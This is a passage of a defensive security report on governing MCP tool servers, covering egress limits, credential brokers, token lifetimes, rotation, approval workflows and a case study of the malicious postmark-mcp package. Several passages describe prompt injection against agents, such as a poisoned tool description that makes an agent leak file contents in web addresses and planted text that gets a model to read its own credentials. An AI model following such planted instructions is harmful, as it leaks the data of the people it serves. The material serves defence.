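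An organisation can't restrict where a remote server sends data, because the server runs on its operator's machine. Obot states that its domain lists don't cover remote servers. The organisation can still decide whether its own machines may contact the remote server. On Databricks, a workspace with restricted access can call an outside MCP server only if an administrator has listed the server's domain.

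A server that searches the web or reads arbitrary pages is of little use if it can reach only five listed sites. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes sending such tasks through a proxy that inspects the traffic and asks for a person's approval. Claude Code's sandbox can ask the user each time a command needs a new host. Both are reasonable for a task that visits three sites, but someone doing research across 50 will probably start approving hosts without looking at them.

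Limiting a tool to read requests doesn't stop it from sending data out, because the web address in a request can carry data. Bühler and colleagues describe a poisoned tool description that instructs an agent to put a file's contents into the address of a page it requests. Keeping private data away from the tool is more effective. Errico and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A web-reading tool supplies the last two, so an agent using one should, where possible, work in a session with no private files or company servers connected.

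Such a tool also doesn't need to reach the company's internal network. A rule that blocks private addresses and allows everything else is easy to write, even in Kubernetes, which can't filter by domain name. Obot applies such a rule as a separate built-in policy. The rule prevents a misdirected web tool from reaching internal databases, but the tool can still send any data it receives from the agent to any public website.

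## Storing, issuing and revoking a server's credentials

An egress policy can confine a compromised server to one issue tracker, but the server can still do anything there that its credentials allow. An attacker who copies the credentials can also use them from another machine, where the organisation's egress policy doesn't apply.

Most API keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta (2026) points out that nothing in a request made with one proves that the sender is the intended holder.

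### How a secret reaches the server

| Method | Who can read the secret | How long it stays readable | How long a stolen copy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext configuration | Any program under the user's account, and anyone with a copy of the file | As long as any copy exists | Until someone revokes it |
| Environment variable | All code in the server, and often other programs under the same account | While the server runs | Until someone revokes it |
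| Vault lookup at start-up | The same readers as for an environment variable | While the server runs | Until someone revokes it |
| OAuth token | The program that holds it, such as the host or a remote server | Until that program deletes it | Often about an hour, but much longer for a refresh token |
| Workload identity | The server, which receives temporary tokens | While the server runs | Minutes to hours |
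| Broker | The broker | As long as the broker keeps it | The server has no real secret to steal |

The first two methods are usually used together, as with Ana's search key, because under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, local servers should get their credentials from the environment.

OAuth lets a user sign in to a service in a browser and grant a program limited access without giving the program a password. The program receives an access token, which expires, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. A remote server may involve two sets of tokens. The host presents one to the server, and the server presents another to a service such as GitHub.

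With workload identity, the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity to other services, so nobody has to store a password or key. Microsoft's *MCP01* recommends this as the default for servers hosted in Microsoft's cloud. The draft specification *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) gives each agent session an identity certificate that lasts an hour by default. Workload identity works only with services that accept it, so if Ana's search provider accepts only API keys, she still needs a key.

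### How many servers rely on static keys

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports an early large survey by the security company Astrix, which used a language model to read the README files of 5,205 repositories. Based on the model's output, 88% of the servers need credentials. About 53% use static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. Of the API keys, 79% reach the server through environment variables.

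Another 26.4% of the servers mention credentials of a type that the model couldn't identify. Among the servers with an identified type, static credentials account for about 86%. The 88% is less certain, because Skverer thinks the model was often wrong about whether a server needs credentials. A README may also describe only the simplest set-up. Astrix sells credential security and released a tool with the study, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

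Another vendor's figures support this. Oliveira and Fiser's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* examined 19,402 server codebases for Trend Micro and found that 48% recommend putting secrets in a `.env` file, a plaintext list of environment variables.

Newer figures exist for remote servers, but they measure how a host proves its identity to the server, not how the server reaches other services. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used a static token or key. Padilla found that 380 of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. The two studies selected their servers differently, so the difference between their results doesn't show a trend.

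Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one security flaw in each. Of these servers, 96.6% had flaws in how they automatically register new clients, which can help an attacker trick a user into granting access to the attacker's program. The 119 were the servers that supported automatic registration and that the researchers could test from start to finish, so the rate may differ for the other 2,309 OAuth servers. MCP has since deprecated this form of registration.

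Server authors rarely publish code that mishandles secrets in ways a pattern scan can detect. Kraishan's scanner found insecure secret handling in 0.69% of servers, or 0.26% after correction for false alarms. Keys are more likely to leak from the configuration files that users write. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when the company found them.

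GitGuardian sells secret detection, and its count doesn't show what share of all configuration files contain a secret. The company partly blames official setup guides, some of which show users how to put an API key directly into a file that they may later publish with their code. It also found hardcoded secrets of any kind in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones.

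### Keys on the local disk

A configuration file can expose a key to other users of the same machine. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that in 2025 tests on macOS, any user of the machine could read Claude Desktop's configuration file. The coding assistants Cursor and Windsurf stored conversation logs with the same loose permissions, which exposed any key typed into the chat.

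A community server for the design tool Figma saved its token in a file that other users could read and, on some machines, overwrite. An attacker who replaced the token could connect the victim to the attacker's own Figma account, where the victim might save confidential designs.

These products may have changed since then. Stricter file permissions would stop other users from reading the file, but malware running under Ana's account can read any file she can. Backup software may also copy the file to cloud storage. Trail of Bits recommends using the operating system's credential store, such as the macOS keychain, which encrypts its contents.

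Removing a key from one file may leave many other copies. GitGuardian analysed data that malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found that each working secret appeared, on average, in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. More than half of the machines were automated build systems, so the average for laptops may differ.

A key can also end up in the model's context, the text the model can read during a session. Microsoft warns that a later user might retrieve the key by asking for it, and recommends removing secrets from tool output before the output reaches the model.

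### What a vault protects

A vault is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form, controls who can fetch them and logs each access. Astrix's tool is a wrapper for local servers. The host starts the wrapper, which fetches the key from Amazon's vault and then starts the server with the key in an environment variable. Oliveira and Fiser built a similar wrapper around the operating system's credential store.

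With either tool, the configuration file contains only a reference to the key, so someone who finds the file in a backup or a public repository doesn't get the key. But the running server still has the key in an environment variable. A hijacked library that copies environment variables would get it, and the vault's log would show only a normal lookup at start-up. Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper doesn't reduce a key's permissions or shorten its lifetime.

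A server could instead fetch the key from the vault for each request and discard it afterwards. This keeps the key in memory for less time, but malicious code inside the server can fetch it from the vault too. Even with a wrapper, something on the machine needs permission to open the vault, and malware in Ana's account may be able to use that permission.

### A request through a broker

A credential broker sits on the server's outgoing connection and keeps the real key out of the server. The steps below combine descriptions from two vendors, Infisical and Lens (in *Credential Bindings*), and apply them to Ana's tracker server.

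1. An administrator gives the broker the tracker key and binds it to `acme.tracker.example`. The server gets a placeholder instead of the key, and its container trusts the broker's certificates so that the broker can decrypt its traffic.
2. The server asks the tracker for the open bugs and includes the placeholder. Its network settings send the request to the broker.
3. The broker identifies the server and checks that it may contact the tracker.
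4. The broker checks that the destination matches the one bound to the key. It then replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. The broker opens a new encrypted connection to the tracker and forwards the request, which the tracker treats like any other.
6. The broker returns the list of bugs to the server.

ZenML describes a variant without a placeholder, in which the proxy adds the key to any request for the matching host.

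If a hijacked library sends the placeholder to an attacker's machine, the broker finds no key bound to that destination, so the attacker receives only a meaningless string. The library can still use the key through the broker, for example to delete issues. It could even request a new API key from the tracker and read it in the reply, so the server's account shouldn't have permission to create credentials.

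What a broker protects against depends on where it sits. In the flow Posta describes, a gateway stores each user's GitHub token and adds it to requests to the tool server, which then calls GitHub. The agent never receives the token, but the tool server does, and a malicious library there could copy it. To protect against a compromised server, the broker has to sit between the server and the online service.

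Much of the writing on brokers focuses on the agent because it may run untrusted code. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that code written by the model used to run in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only needed a planted instruction that got the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the tokens to a vault, and a separate proxy now fetches them when the agent calls a tool.

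Hartman would have the broker issue short-lived tokens wherever a service supports them, so that the agent can contact the service directly and avoid a bottleneck. Posta, whose company sells a gateway that adds credentials to requests, thinks most organisations should prefer a gateway because many services don't offer suitable tokens, and even a temporary token can leak.

The choice between the two designs can depend on the service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all issue short-lived tokens for their clouds, so a server that uses only one of these clouds may not need a broker on every request. Ana's search key has no short-lived equivalent, so only the design that adds the key at the broker works for it. Hartman also describes handing over the real key and revoking it after the task, but advises against this for new systems because the key stays live if revocation fails.

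### The broker as a target

A broker gathers many credentials in one place, so a single break-in could give an attacker 40 employees' keys. Without the broker, the attacker may have to compromise 40 laptops to get them. Hartman rates a compromise of the broker as critical, the highest severity in the draft.

GitGuardian found a comparable risk at Smithery, which hosts tool servers for other people. A flaw in how Smithery built its containers exposed a token with excessive permissions. That token gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to thousands of customers' keys.

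Hartman's main defence is to split the broker in two. One part approves or rejects requests and never handles credentials. The other, which runs without a command shell, holds the credentials and acts only on signed approvals. It erases each credential from memory after use, though it must still hold the credential there briefly. Posta's company encrypts the stored tokens and has a separate service authorise each decryption.

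The broker's code needs unusually careful testing. In *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, Bhinder (2026) warns that a bug could leak a key, insert the wrong one or let requests through unchecked. Bhinder describes adding support for a widely used vault to an open-source broker at TRM Labs. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, and other AI agents reviewed it under human supervision. The reviewers found that the broker never validated one of its own access tokens at start-up, so a bad token would have caused a silent failure later.

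A failed broker can also stop every server that relies on it. Hartman's design refuses requests when an essential part is unavailable, but allows an emergency bypass that needs two people and expires after 30 minutes by default. An organisation could run separate brokers for different departments, such as finance and engineering, so that one failure or break-in affects fewer credentials.

A well-maintained broker is probably easier to defend than hundreds of keys spread across an organisation's laptops. A small team with three low-value keys may do better with the operating system's credential store. There seem to be no published measurements of how many thefts brokers prevent, so this judgement is based on how brokers work.

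### How long stolen access lasts

If an attacker steals a credential at a random moment, on average half of its lifetime remains. An administrator key that expires after a year would work for about six months after the theft. A one-hour read-only token would work for about half an hour, and the attacker couldn't use it to change or delete anything.

Half an hour may still be enough to do serious harm. At ten records a second, a script could copy 18,000 customer records in that time. Many static keys never expire, so assuming a lifetime of one year is optimistic. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

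The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets only one token. Suppose a hijacked library runs inside Ana's tracker server for 14 days before somebody removes it. Each time the one-hour token expires, the server requests another, as it normally would, and the library can read the new one. It could go through 336 tokens in that time without losing access. The lifetime of the tokens matters mainly after the library is gone:

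| What the server held | Access during the 14 days | Average or maximum access afterwards, if nobody revokes anything |
|---|---|---|
| One-year key | Yes | About six months on average |
| One-hour token, renewed by the server | Yes | One hour at most |
| One-hour token and a refresh token, both copied by the attacker | Yes | Until the attacker can no longer renew |
| Placeholder for a key held by a broker | Yes, through the broker | None |

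These figures assume that the attacker didn't use the access to create another credential.

Hartman's draft makes tokens non-renewable, so the agent has to prove its identity again to get a new one. On a tool server, this would stop an attacker who had copied only a token. A hijacked library would probably pass the identity check, because it runs inside the approved process. Stopping it requires a limit imposed from outside the server, such as refusing new tokens once Ana's task has ended or she has signed out.

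That is awkward for long tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation says the July 2026 version of MCP clarifies how clients can request refresh tokens for such work. An agent that works overnight may need a refresh token, but a server that only answers questions while Ana is at her desk usually doesn't, because she can sign in again the next morning.

Some tokens are bound to a private key that the holder uses to sign each request, so a thief who has only the token can't produce the signature. This protection works only if the service checks the signature, and Posta notes that GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and most online services' OAuth tokens don't support binding. Binding also does little against code inside the server that can use the private key.

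### Narrow permissions and separate identities

Giving a server narrow permissions, such as read-only access to a tracker's issues, limits the harm a compromise can do while it lasts. If a service doesn't offer permissions that narrow, a broker that checks each request may be able to enforce them.

Under MCP's rules, clients should request only the permissions they need and ask for more when a call requires them. Each new request should include the permissions granted earlier, so a token can accumulate permissions over a long session. Starting each unrelated task with a new, minimal token would avoid this.

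Anthropic cautions against relying on narrow permissions alone. This approach depends on an assumption about what a model can't do with a limited token, and that assumption becomes less safe as models improve. Even with a token that can only create issues, an agent could plant instructions for another agent that reads those issues.

Each server should also have its own identity. If 20 servers share one account, that account needs every permission that any of them uses. If one server deletes an issue, the issue tracker's log can't show which one did it, and revoking the account's key interrupts all 20. Separate accounts take more work to set up, but the security team can shut down one server without affecting the others.

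A server that acts for several people should keep their access separate. Posta's gateway stores tokens by user and service, so it uses each user's GitHub token only for that user's requests. A shared server with a single powerful account could let one employee reach another's private projects.

Servers shouldn't forward a user's token to another service either. MCP forbids this and requires each server to accept only tokens issued for it. Kraishan estimates that 0.54% of scanned servers forward tokens anyway. When they do, the other service records the server's actions under the user's name, which can mislead an investigator.

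### Rotation and revocation

Rotation means regularly replacing a credential, even if nobody suspects a theft. Replacing a key every 30 days instead of once a year would cut the average time a thief could use a stolen key from six months to 15 days. To avoid an interruption, the team can create the new key, give it to the server, check that the server works with it, and then revoke the old one.

GitGuardian explains that many teams put off rotating a key because they have copied it into build systems, container images and other teams' settings, and replacing it could break any of them. A vault or broker makes rotation easier because the team changes the key in one place. In testing, Bhinder changed a secret in the vault and confirmed that the broker picked up the new value. A server that received its key in an environment variable at start-up has to be restarted, because the variable doesn't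 change when the vault does.

After a compromise, the team should normally stop the server or cut off its network access before issuing a new key, because the attacker would get any key given to a server that still contains the malicious library. The team can then cancel the server's refresh tokens, workload identity or broker access so that nothing can obtain new tokens, and revoke any tokens still active.

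Next, the team should search the service's logs for keys or accounts that the attacker created, and remove them. The team should issue new credentials only after that, and only to a clean copy of the server. As an exception to this order, the team should immediately revoke any administrator key that the attacker may have copied, even if this interrupts other work, because the attacker could still use the key elsewhere after the server is stopped.

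Revocation may take time to take effect. Hartman notes that services can cache an earlier authorization decision and keep accepting a revoked token for a while. Short token lifetimes limit this delay. Another draft, the IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), proposes cascading revocation, in which cancelling a credential also cancels the tokens derived from it, so the team would not have to find each one by hand.

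Deleting a leaked key from a file or making a public repository private doesn't revoke the key. GitGuardian found credentials that still worked after their owners had closed public access to the systems that exposed them.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key or token that no legitimate program should use. Hartman calls these canary credentials and recommends placing some in the credential store. Any attempt to use one raises an alarm and ends the session responsible.

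An organisation could also put a decoy key in Ana's configuration file, next to her search key. A thief who copied the file and tried every key would trigger an alarm. If each laptop had a different decoy, the alarm would show which laptop the key came from. The decoy should give no access to real data, and nobody should configure a server to use it.

False alarms should be rare, but a secret scanner that tests whether the keys it finds still work could cause one, so the team should configure the scanner to recognize the decoys. The decoys won't expose an attacker who uses only the real search key, or a library that misuses a permitted connection through the broker.

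A decoy credential triggers an alert after the theft, when the real keys from the same file may still work. The team therefore needs a list of the credentials stored beside each decoy so that it can revoke them at once.

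## How organisations join review and runtime controls

All three runtime controls depend on decisions made during review. A scanner can detect drift only if it has a record of the approved version, a proxy needs a list of permitted hosts, and somebody has to choose what the server's account may do. An organisation can write these decisions in one approval record and configure every control from it.

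### One server from request to removal

Suppose Ana's team wants the issue-tracker server, and her company has a process like the one Microsoft describes for its own staff. Ana starts with a request. Microsoft asks a server's owner to declare what the server does, which kinds of data it handles, how callers authenticate, where it runs and who is on call for it. Ana adds that her team only needs to read issues, so the administrator can leave write access out of the server's account.

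The reviewer checks the publisher, code, libraries and tool descriptions, then connects to the server as an agent's client would. Microsoft's reviewers use this stage to confirm that the server contacts only approved hosts and that destructive actions prompt the user for consent. They also test how it copes under load. The approval record might then look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Entry for Ana's server | Who or what uses it |
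|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ana's team, with a named deputy | Whoever handles an alert |
| Purpose and data | Read issues, some of which name customers | The reviewer, when something changes |
| Start command | The exact command and arguments | The host application's allowlist |
| Container image hash | `sha256:9f2c...` | The fleet scan |
| Tool definition hashes | One for each of two tools | The host or gateway, at each connection |
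| Destinations | `acme.tracker.example`, port 443 | The egress proxy |
| Account permissions | Read issues in one project | The tracker's administrator and the credential broker |
| Next review | In six months, or after any change | The review team's calendar |

*How to govern and operationalise MCP server infrastructure across an engineering organisation*, a guide from the consultancy SoftwareSeni, suggests another useful field, which lists the agents that depend on the server. The team can use it to see whom to warn before switching the server off. The guide attributes this field to Microsoft, but Microsoft's own account doesn't list it among the declarations.

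Next, an administrator deploys the server with the restrictions in the record. If people instead maintain the scanner's hashes, the proxy's list and the account's permissions separately, the three will stop matching. An engineer might add a host to the proxy to fix an urgent problem and never update the record, and nobody could later tell whether a reviewer had approved that host. Microsoft plans to keep allowlists, consent rules and egress limits in versioned files that it can test automatically before they take effect. Anyone who can edit such a file can loosen every control at once, so a second person should approve each change.

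Once the server is running, the controls produce findings that go back to the reviewer:

| Finding | Immediate response | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The image hash differs | Stop that copy | Which packages changed, and why? |
| A tool is new or its definition has changed | Block that tool | Does it still fit the approved purpose? |
| The proxy denied a new host | Keep the host blocked | Does the server need it? |
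| The tracker refused a write request | Leave the permissions alone | Has Ana's work changed, or is something misusing the account? |
| A listed package has a known flaw | Update or restrict the server, depending on severity | Is the fixed version safe to approve? |
| Nobody has used the server for 90 days | Ask the owner | Can the team remove it? |

Microsoft wants re-review to interrupt people as little as possible, so it aims to pause only high-risk actions when a tool's description changes and resume them automatically once a reviewer approves. Ana could keep reading issues in the meantime. But a pause stops only the agent's calls to the affected tools. If the server's code has changed, the new code can still run and use whatever access the server has, so a different image hash justifies stopping the whole server.

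Eventually Ana's team changes trackers, or Ana leaves. SoftwareSeni advises setting a deadline for finding a new owner. If nobody takes over, the organisation announces a shutdown date and gives users time to move. Microsoft also retires stale inventory entries, but deleting an entry doesn't uninstall the server or cancel its key. The team still has to take the server off the host's allowlist, revoke its credentials, delete its egress rule and remove the copies on people's machines. It makes sense to keep the record, marked as retired, so the security team can identify any forgotten copy that a later scan finds.

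### What companies say about their own practice

The network company Cloudflare decided early that local servers were a security liability, because each employee chose what to run and when to update it. Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026) describes what replaced them. To connect an internal system, an employee gets approval from an AI governance team, copies a template, writes the tool definitions and deploys the server on the company's own platform. The template blocks write actions by default, logs activity and manages secrets, so the employee doesn't have to build these controls.

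Cloudflare's staff reach tool servers through a portal that shows each person only the servers they may use. The portal can also replace a long catalogue of tools with two general ones that find and call the rest. With four internal servers connected, this cut the tool definitions from about 9,400 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to about 600. The reduction gives teams a reason to use the approved route. However, Cloudflare sells the portal and recommends it in the post.

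Pinterest also prefers servers that it hosts itself. Pinterest engineer Tan Wang writes in a 2026 post that each production server needs an owning team, an entry in the internal registry, and approval from security and from legal and privacy reviewers. Some also need a generative-AI review. The reviewers decide which groups of employees may use the server, and internal services can check a user's permission with the registry before an agent makes a call. The server that queries Pinterest's data through Presto can be reached from a chat tool that most employees use daily, but only approved business groups can open a session with it.

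Pinterest exempts one-off experiments from its review, and engineers may still run local servers to experiment. The exemption makes it easier to try things, but a company that allows it should at least keep production credentials out of experiments and set an end date for each one.

Uber has a gateway between its agents and its internal services. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, which summarises a 2026 conference talk by two Uber managers, a language model converts the definitions of more than 10,000 internal services into tool descriptions. The owners of each service choose which tools to expose. Every change goes through code review and a security scan before deployment, and servers from outside the company face stricter checks. The gateway also blocks write operations to critical services.

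Microsoft describes the approval record, the comparison of tool descriptions and the short-lived tokens as current practice. Automatic handling of unknown servers is still a goal. The system would create a draft registration, notify the likely owner and block the server's calls until someone had vetted it. Microsoft says reviews have become faster and unmanaged servers less common, but gives no numbers.

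None of these four accounts reports how many servers the reviewers rejected, how long approval takes or how many attacks the controls stopped. They are good evidence that large companies can run such a process, but readers can infer little from them about how much safer it makes those companies.

Other vendor documents describe features that customers can buy or turn on. Anthropic's guide to managed settings explains how a customer can restrict Claude Code to chosen servers, and GitHub's announcement does the same for Copilot, but neither describes how the company approves servers for its own employees. Microsoft has published documents on both customer features and its own practice, and they agree on credentials. Microsoft's *MCP01* advises cloud customers to prefer managed identities, its form of workload identity, and the company's internal services use managed identities or signed credentials.

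Buyers should also check which stage of a server's life a feature covers. An open-source registry from Amazon Web Services (AWS) scans each server when somebody registers it. This automates part of the review but can't detect changes made later. With JFrog's product, an administrator marks servers as allowed in a catalogue and copies the generated settings into Claude's administration console. This connects the approval decision to the host's allowlist, but not to the egress policy or the server's permissions.

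### Official and industry guidance

Four organisations have published widely cited guidance on securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The project that maintains MCP has a page of security practices that, like many technical standards, uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. OWASP lists ten main risks, including exposed secrets, tampered dependencies and unapproved servers. The NSA issued its recommendations in May 2026. CIS's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) applies an existing set of general security controls to MCP.

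| Guidance | Before approval | While the server is in use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | A host that offers one-click installation must show the full command and get the user's consent | Servers must reject tokens issued for other services; hosts should sandbox local servers | Conditions for following the standard |
| OWASP's list | Treats dependency tampering and tool poisoning as top risks | Treats missing logs and unapproved servers as top risks | Beta version in pilot testing |
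| NSA | The strictest available code audit; maintained projects; an internal registry | Sandboxes, a filtering proxy, logs, patch tracking and regular network scans | Recommendations |
| CIS | An allowlist, signed software and provenance checks | Drift detection, with new capabilities denied by default | Voluntary |

None of these documents is law. The MCP documentation uses "must" to define correct behaviour, but the NSA points out that the project itself admits the protocol can't enforce its security principles. CIS says its guide "requires" allowlists and drift detection, but that applies only to organisations that choose to follow the guide. Guidance becomes binding when a customer writes it into a contract or a company makes it internal policy. Pinterest's security standard binds its engineers this way, because they can't put a server into production without the approvals.

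The documents agree on narrow permissions, and none relies on a single review. OWASP has also published two practical guides. *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) covers sandboxing, server discovery, approval processes and human oversight. The other, from February 2026, is for server developers. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, it calls for containers and cryptographic signatures on tools and bans forwarding a user's token to another service, which the MCP project also bans.

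The sources differ more over gateways. CIS wants the server or gateway, never the model, to decide whether a call is allowed, and Uber's system depends on a gateway. The NSA warns that proxies designed to inspect MCP messages are still immature and should be used cautiously around sensitive data. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues for enforcement beyond the gateway. These positions are compatible if a company uses the gateway to check agents' calls and relies on ordinary network and account restrictions for everything else.

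The NSA prefers local servers mainly because it is concerned about private data leaving the organisation. Cloudflare decided to abandon them because it objects to software that employees choose and update themselves. A server that the organisation hosts centrally on its own systems would address both concerns.

The MCP project recommends an egress proxy only for host-side clients that run on a server and look up sign-in addresses. The proxy is meant to stop a malicious tool server from directing those clients to internal systems. The project separately recommends restricting network access for local tool servers. A company that followed only the proxy advice would have done nothing to stop a tool server from sending data out.

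In late 2025, Errico and colleagues found no specific controls for MCP in the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. They work for security and compliance vendors, one of which sells MCP management, but readers can check this claim against the standards. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore weak evidence that an organisation controls its tool servers.

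### How common these arrangements are

Good survey evidence on how many organisations review or restrict their tool servers is hard to find. For *Building MCP servers in the real world*, Orosz and Nilsson (2025) collected accounts from 46 people for their software-engineering newsletter in December 2025. They describe adoption as widespread, from start-ups to aerospace companies. They ran the survey themselves, and respondents were probably more interested in MCP than most engineers. The sample is useful for learning how people use servers, but it is far too small to estimate what share of companies have an approval process.

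A few companies report heavy use. Uber says that more than 90% of its 5,000-plus engineers use AI tools each month, though some of those tools may not use MCP. Pinterest reports 66,000 tool calls a month from 844 people. It dates these figures to January 2025, only two months after Anthropic released MCP, so the year should probably be 2026. Pinterest also estimates that the calls save 7,000 hours a month, or about six minutes per call. That estimate comes from the servers' owners, who have some reason to overstate the savings.

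### Delay, exceptions and staff time

People who want a new server face most of the delay. Microsoft describes a customer-support team that picked an already approved connector and had a first version working before lunch. An unreviewed server takes longer, and review may not be the only obstacle. Pinterest's engineers complained early on that they had to set up deployment and configuration before they could write any useful code, and the company responded with a shared deployment system. Cloudflare says its template reduces set-up to minutes, but that figure doesn't include the wait for approval.

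Re-reviews can take as much time as new requests. Suppose a company has 60 approved servers and receives four new requests a month. The times below are only illustrative:

- four new reviews at eight hours each: 32 hours
- one update per server at half an hour each: 30 hours
- 20 alerts at half an hour each: 10 hours

The total is 72 hours a month, a little under half of one full-time job. If teams shared servers and the company needed only 30 of them, the updates would take 15 hours a month instead of 30. Encouraging people to reuse approved servers may therefore save more time than speeding up each review.

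Someone also has to deal with exceptions, and some products handle them badly. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* describes a way to send Claude Code's settings to every user without device-management software, but Anthropic notes that these settings apply equally to everyone in the organisation. If the finance team needs one unusual server, the administrator has to allow it for every user or deliver the settings some other way. If the wrong person used the server, a separate account with narrow permissions would limit the harm.

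Controls that interrupt work too often may not last. Aptible, a vendor that built an MCP gateway for its own team, says some approaches are too intrusive for engineers to tolerate, while others miss agents hosted in the cloud. It doesn't report how often either problem occurs, and it has an interest in recommending gateways. Still, an organisation should test a new restriction with a few teams first, because a developer who moves work to a personal laptop escapes every control.

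Stale software is a less visible problem. Kasm, a company that sells isolated workspaces, cites community trackers that counted 30 published vulnerabilities in MCP servers, clients and related infrastructure in January and February 2026, or about one every two days. Most won't affect a given company, but somebody has to check each one, which is quick if the approval records list exact package versions. Security fixes should go to the front of the re-review queue.

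### Isolation first or review first

Kasm argues that organisations should isolate their tools before they write rules about them. A model can't reliably distinguish a user's instruction from one an attacker planted in a document, so even an approved tool may do something harmful. New flaws also appear faster than committees can meet. Kasm cites research from late 2025 in which Ari Marzouk tested AI coding tools for six months, found every one exploitable and reported more than 30 vulnerabilities. Isolation limits the damage even when nobody knows about the flaw. Kasm would add a registry of vetted servers next and written policies last.

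Kasm sells the isolation it recommends, but the argument doesn't depend on its product. A standard container with no credentials and no network access takes some work to build, and a company can then use it for every new local server. Review, by contrast, takes staff time for each server and each update.

The argument for starting with strict review is based on the limits of isolation. Somebody has to understand a server's purpose before choosing the hosts and permissions it needs. An isolated tracker server can still leak data through the tracker if its account can post comments. A company can't put remote servers in containers, so the main protection is to decide carefully whether to connect them and which data and permissions to give them. Reviewers can also reject a server, which removes its risk completely.

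For local servers, isolating first and reviewing afterwards looks like the better default. A developer can try a new server in the standard container with test data, and reviewers then decide what access to add. This avoids much of the delay without trusting an unknown program. Remote servers, and any server that can change valuable data, should be reviewed before anyone connects them. No published comparison shows which order prevents more harm, so this judgement is based on the delay involved and how the controls work.

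### An arrangement for a small organisation

A company with 25 employees and no security team can't copy Uber's system and doesn't need to. Astrix Security's *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* explains that the CIS guides, which Astrix helped write, let an organisation choose controls according to its risk and experience. CIS (2026) has also turned the guidance into a spreadsheet. Even so, a small company will probably do better to start with a few controls that it can maintain:

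1. **Choose one host application and allow about ten servers.** The coding agent Cline recommends an allowlist over a complete ban on local servers, with a check of each server's source code, permissions and maintenance before approval. If the company uses Claude Code, it can send the allowlist through Anthropic's central settings without buying device-management software.
2. **Give each server its own account with the fewest permissions that work.** This usually costs nothing extra, and it also limits remote servers. Keys belong in the operating system's credential store.
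3. **Freeze the local servers and put the riskiest in containers.** A server that holds customer data or a powerful key should come first, with a short list of permitted hosts.
4. **Set aside half a day each month.** One person checks for security fixes, compares the servers on people's laptops with the approved list, and revokes credentials that nobody needs. A second person should know how to do this as well.

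A company can keep the approval records in a single file in its code repository, with one entry per server, and have a colleague approve each change. If the first review of each server takes half a day, ten servers will take one person about a week. Urgent fixes can't wait for the monthly check, so somebody should also subscribe to security notices for the servers on the list.

The company can postpone an MCP gateway, a credential broker and an automated fleet scanner. A broker is worth considering when several people share servers that hold valuable keys, and a scanner when checking laptops by hand takes more than an hour or two a month. If the company can't spare even the monthly half day, it should allow fewer servers.

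## What six real attacks show about each control

Six attacks from September 2025 to November 2026 show how the controls might work in practice. Four reached people through tool servers. The other two hit a memory plugin for AI agents and more than 170 ordinary software packages, and their code arrived the same way a tool server's libraries do. A seventh attack, in October 2026, hit the software project LiteLLM, which one of the six had already targeted.

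Nobody has replayed these attacks against an organisation with all the controls in place. In a few cases, a control was in place during the real attack and the outcome is known. Otherwise, every "would have" below is an inference from how the malicious code worked. It assumes a reviewer who checks the publisher and reads the code, a default-deny egress list for each server, and narrow credentials held by a broker. Weaker controls would have done worse.

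### postmark-mcp (September 2025)

Postmark, which sends email for other companies' software, had an official tool server on GitHub but not on npm. Someone copied the official code, published it on npm as `postmark-mcp` and kept it harmless for 15 versions. According to Koi, the security company that found the attack, the publisher used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

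Version 1.0.16 added one line, which put an address at `giftshop.club` in the BCC field of every email the server sent. The domain appears to belong to another of the developer's projects. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this version to 17 September 2025. The line ran only when an agent sent an email, and it didn't search for files or keys, but the copied emails could contain password resets, invoices and customer data.

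Koi's software flagged the release because the server's behaviour had changed, and its researchers then read the code. The developer didn't answer their questions and deleted the package from npm. That stopped new downloads, but the copies already on people's machines kept working.

Neither Koi nor ThaiCERT names a victim, but Koi guesses that the attack affected about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were by organisations that used the server, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The guess may be much too high, because ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643, only slightly more than Koi's figure for a single week.

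A publisher check would probably have prevented this attack, because Postmark had no npm package for its server and no connection with this package. Reading the code of the first 15 versions would have revealed nothing. An organisation that had frozen one of those versions would have kept a clean copy, and a reviewer comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous version would have had to examine only one added line.

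An egress policy would have had no effect. The server had to contact Postmark to send any email, and Postmark delivered the hidden copy, so the server never connected to the attacker's domain. An MCP gateway would have inspected only the agent's call, before the server added the extra address. A proxy that decrypts requests could have rejected unexpected recipients, but only if somebody had written that rule.

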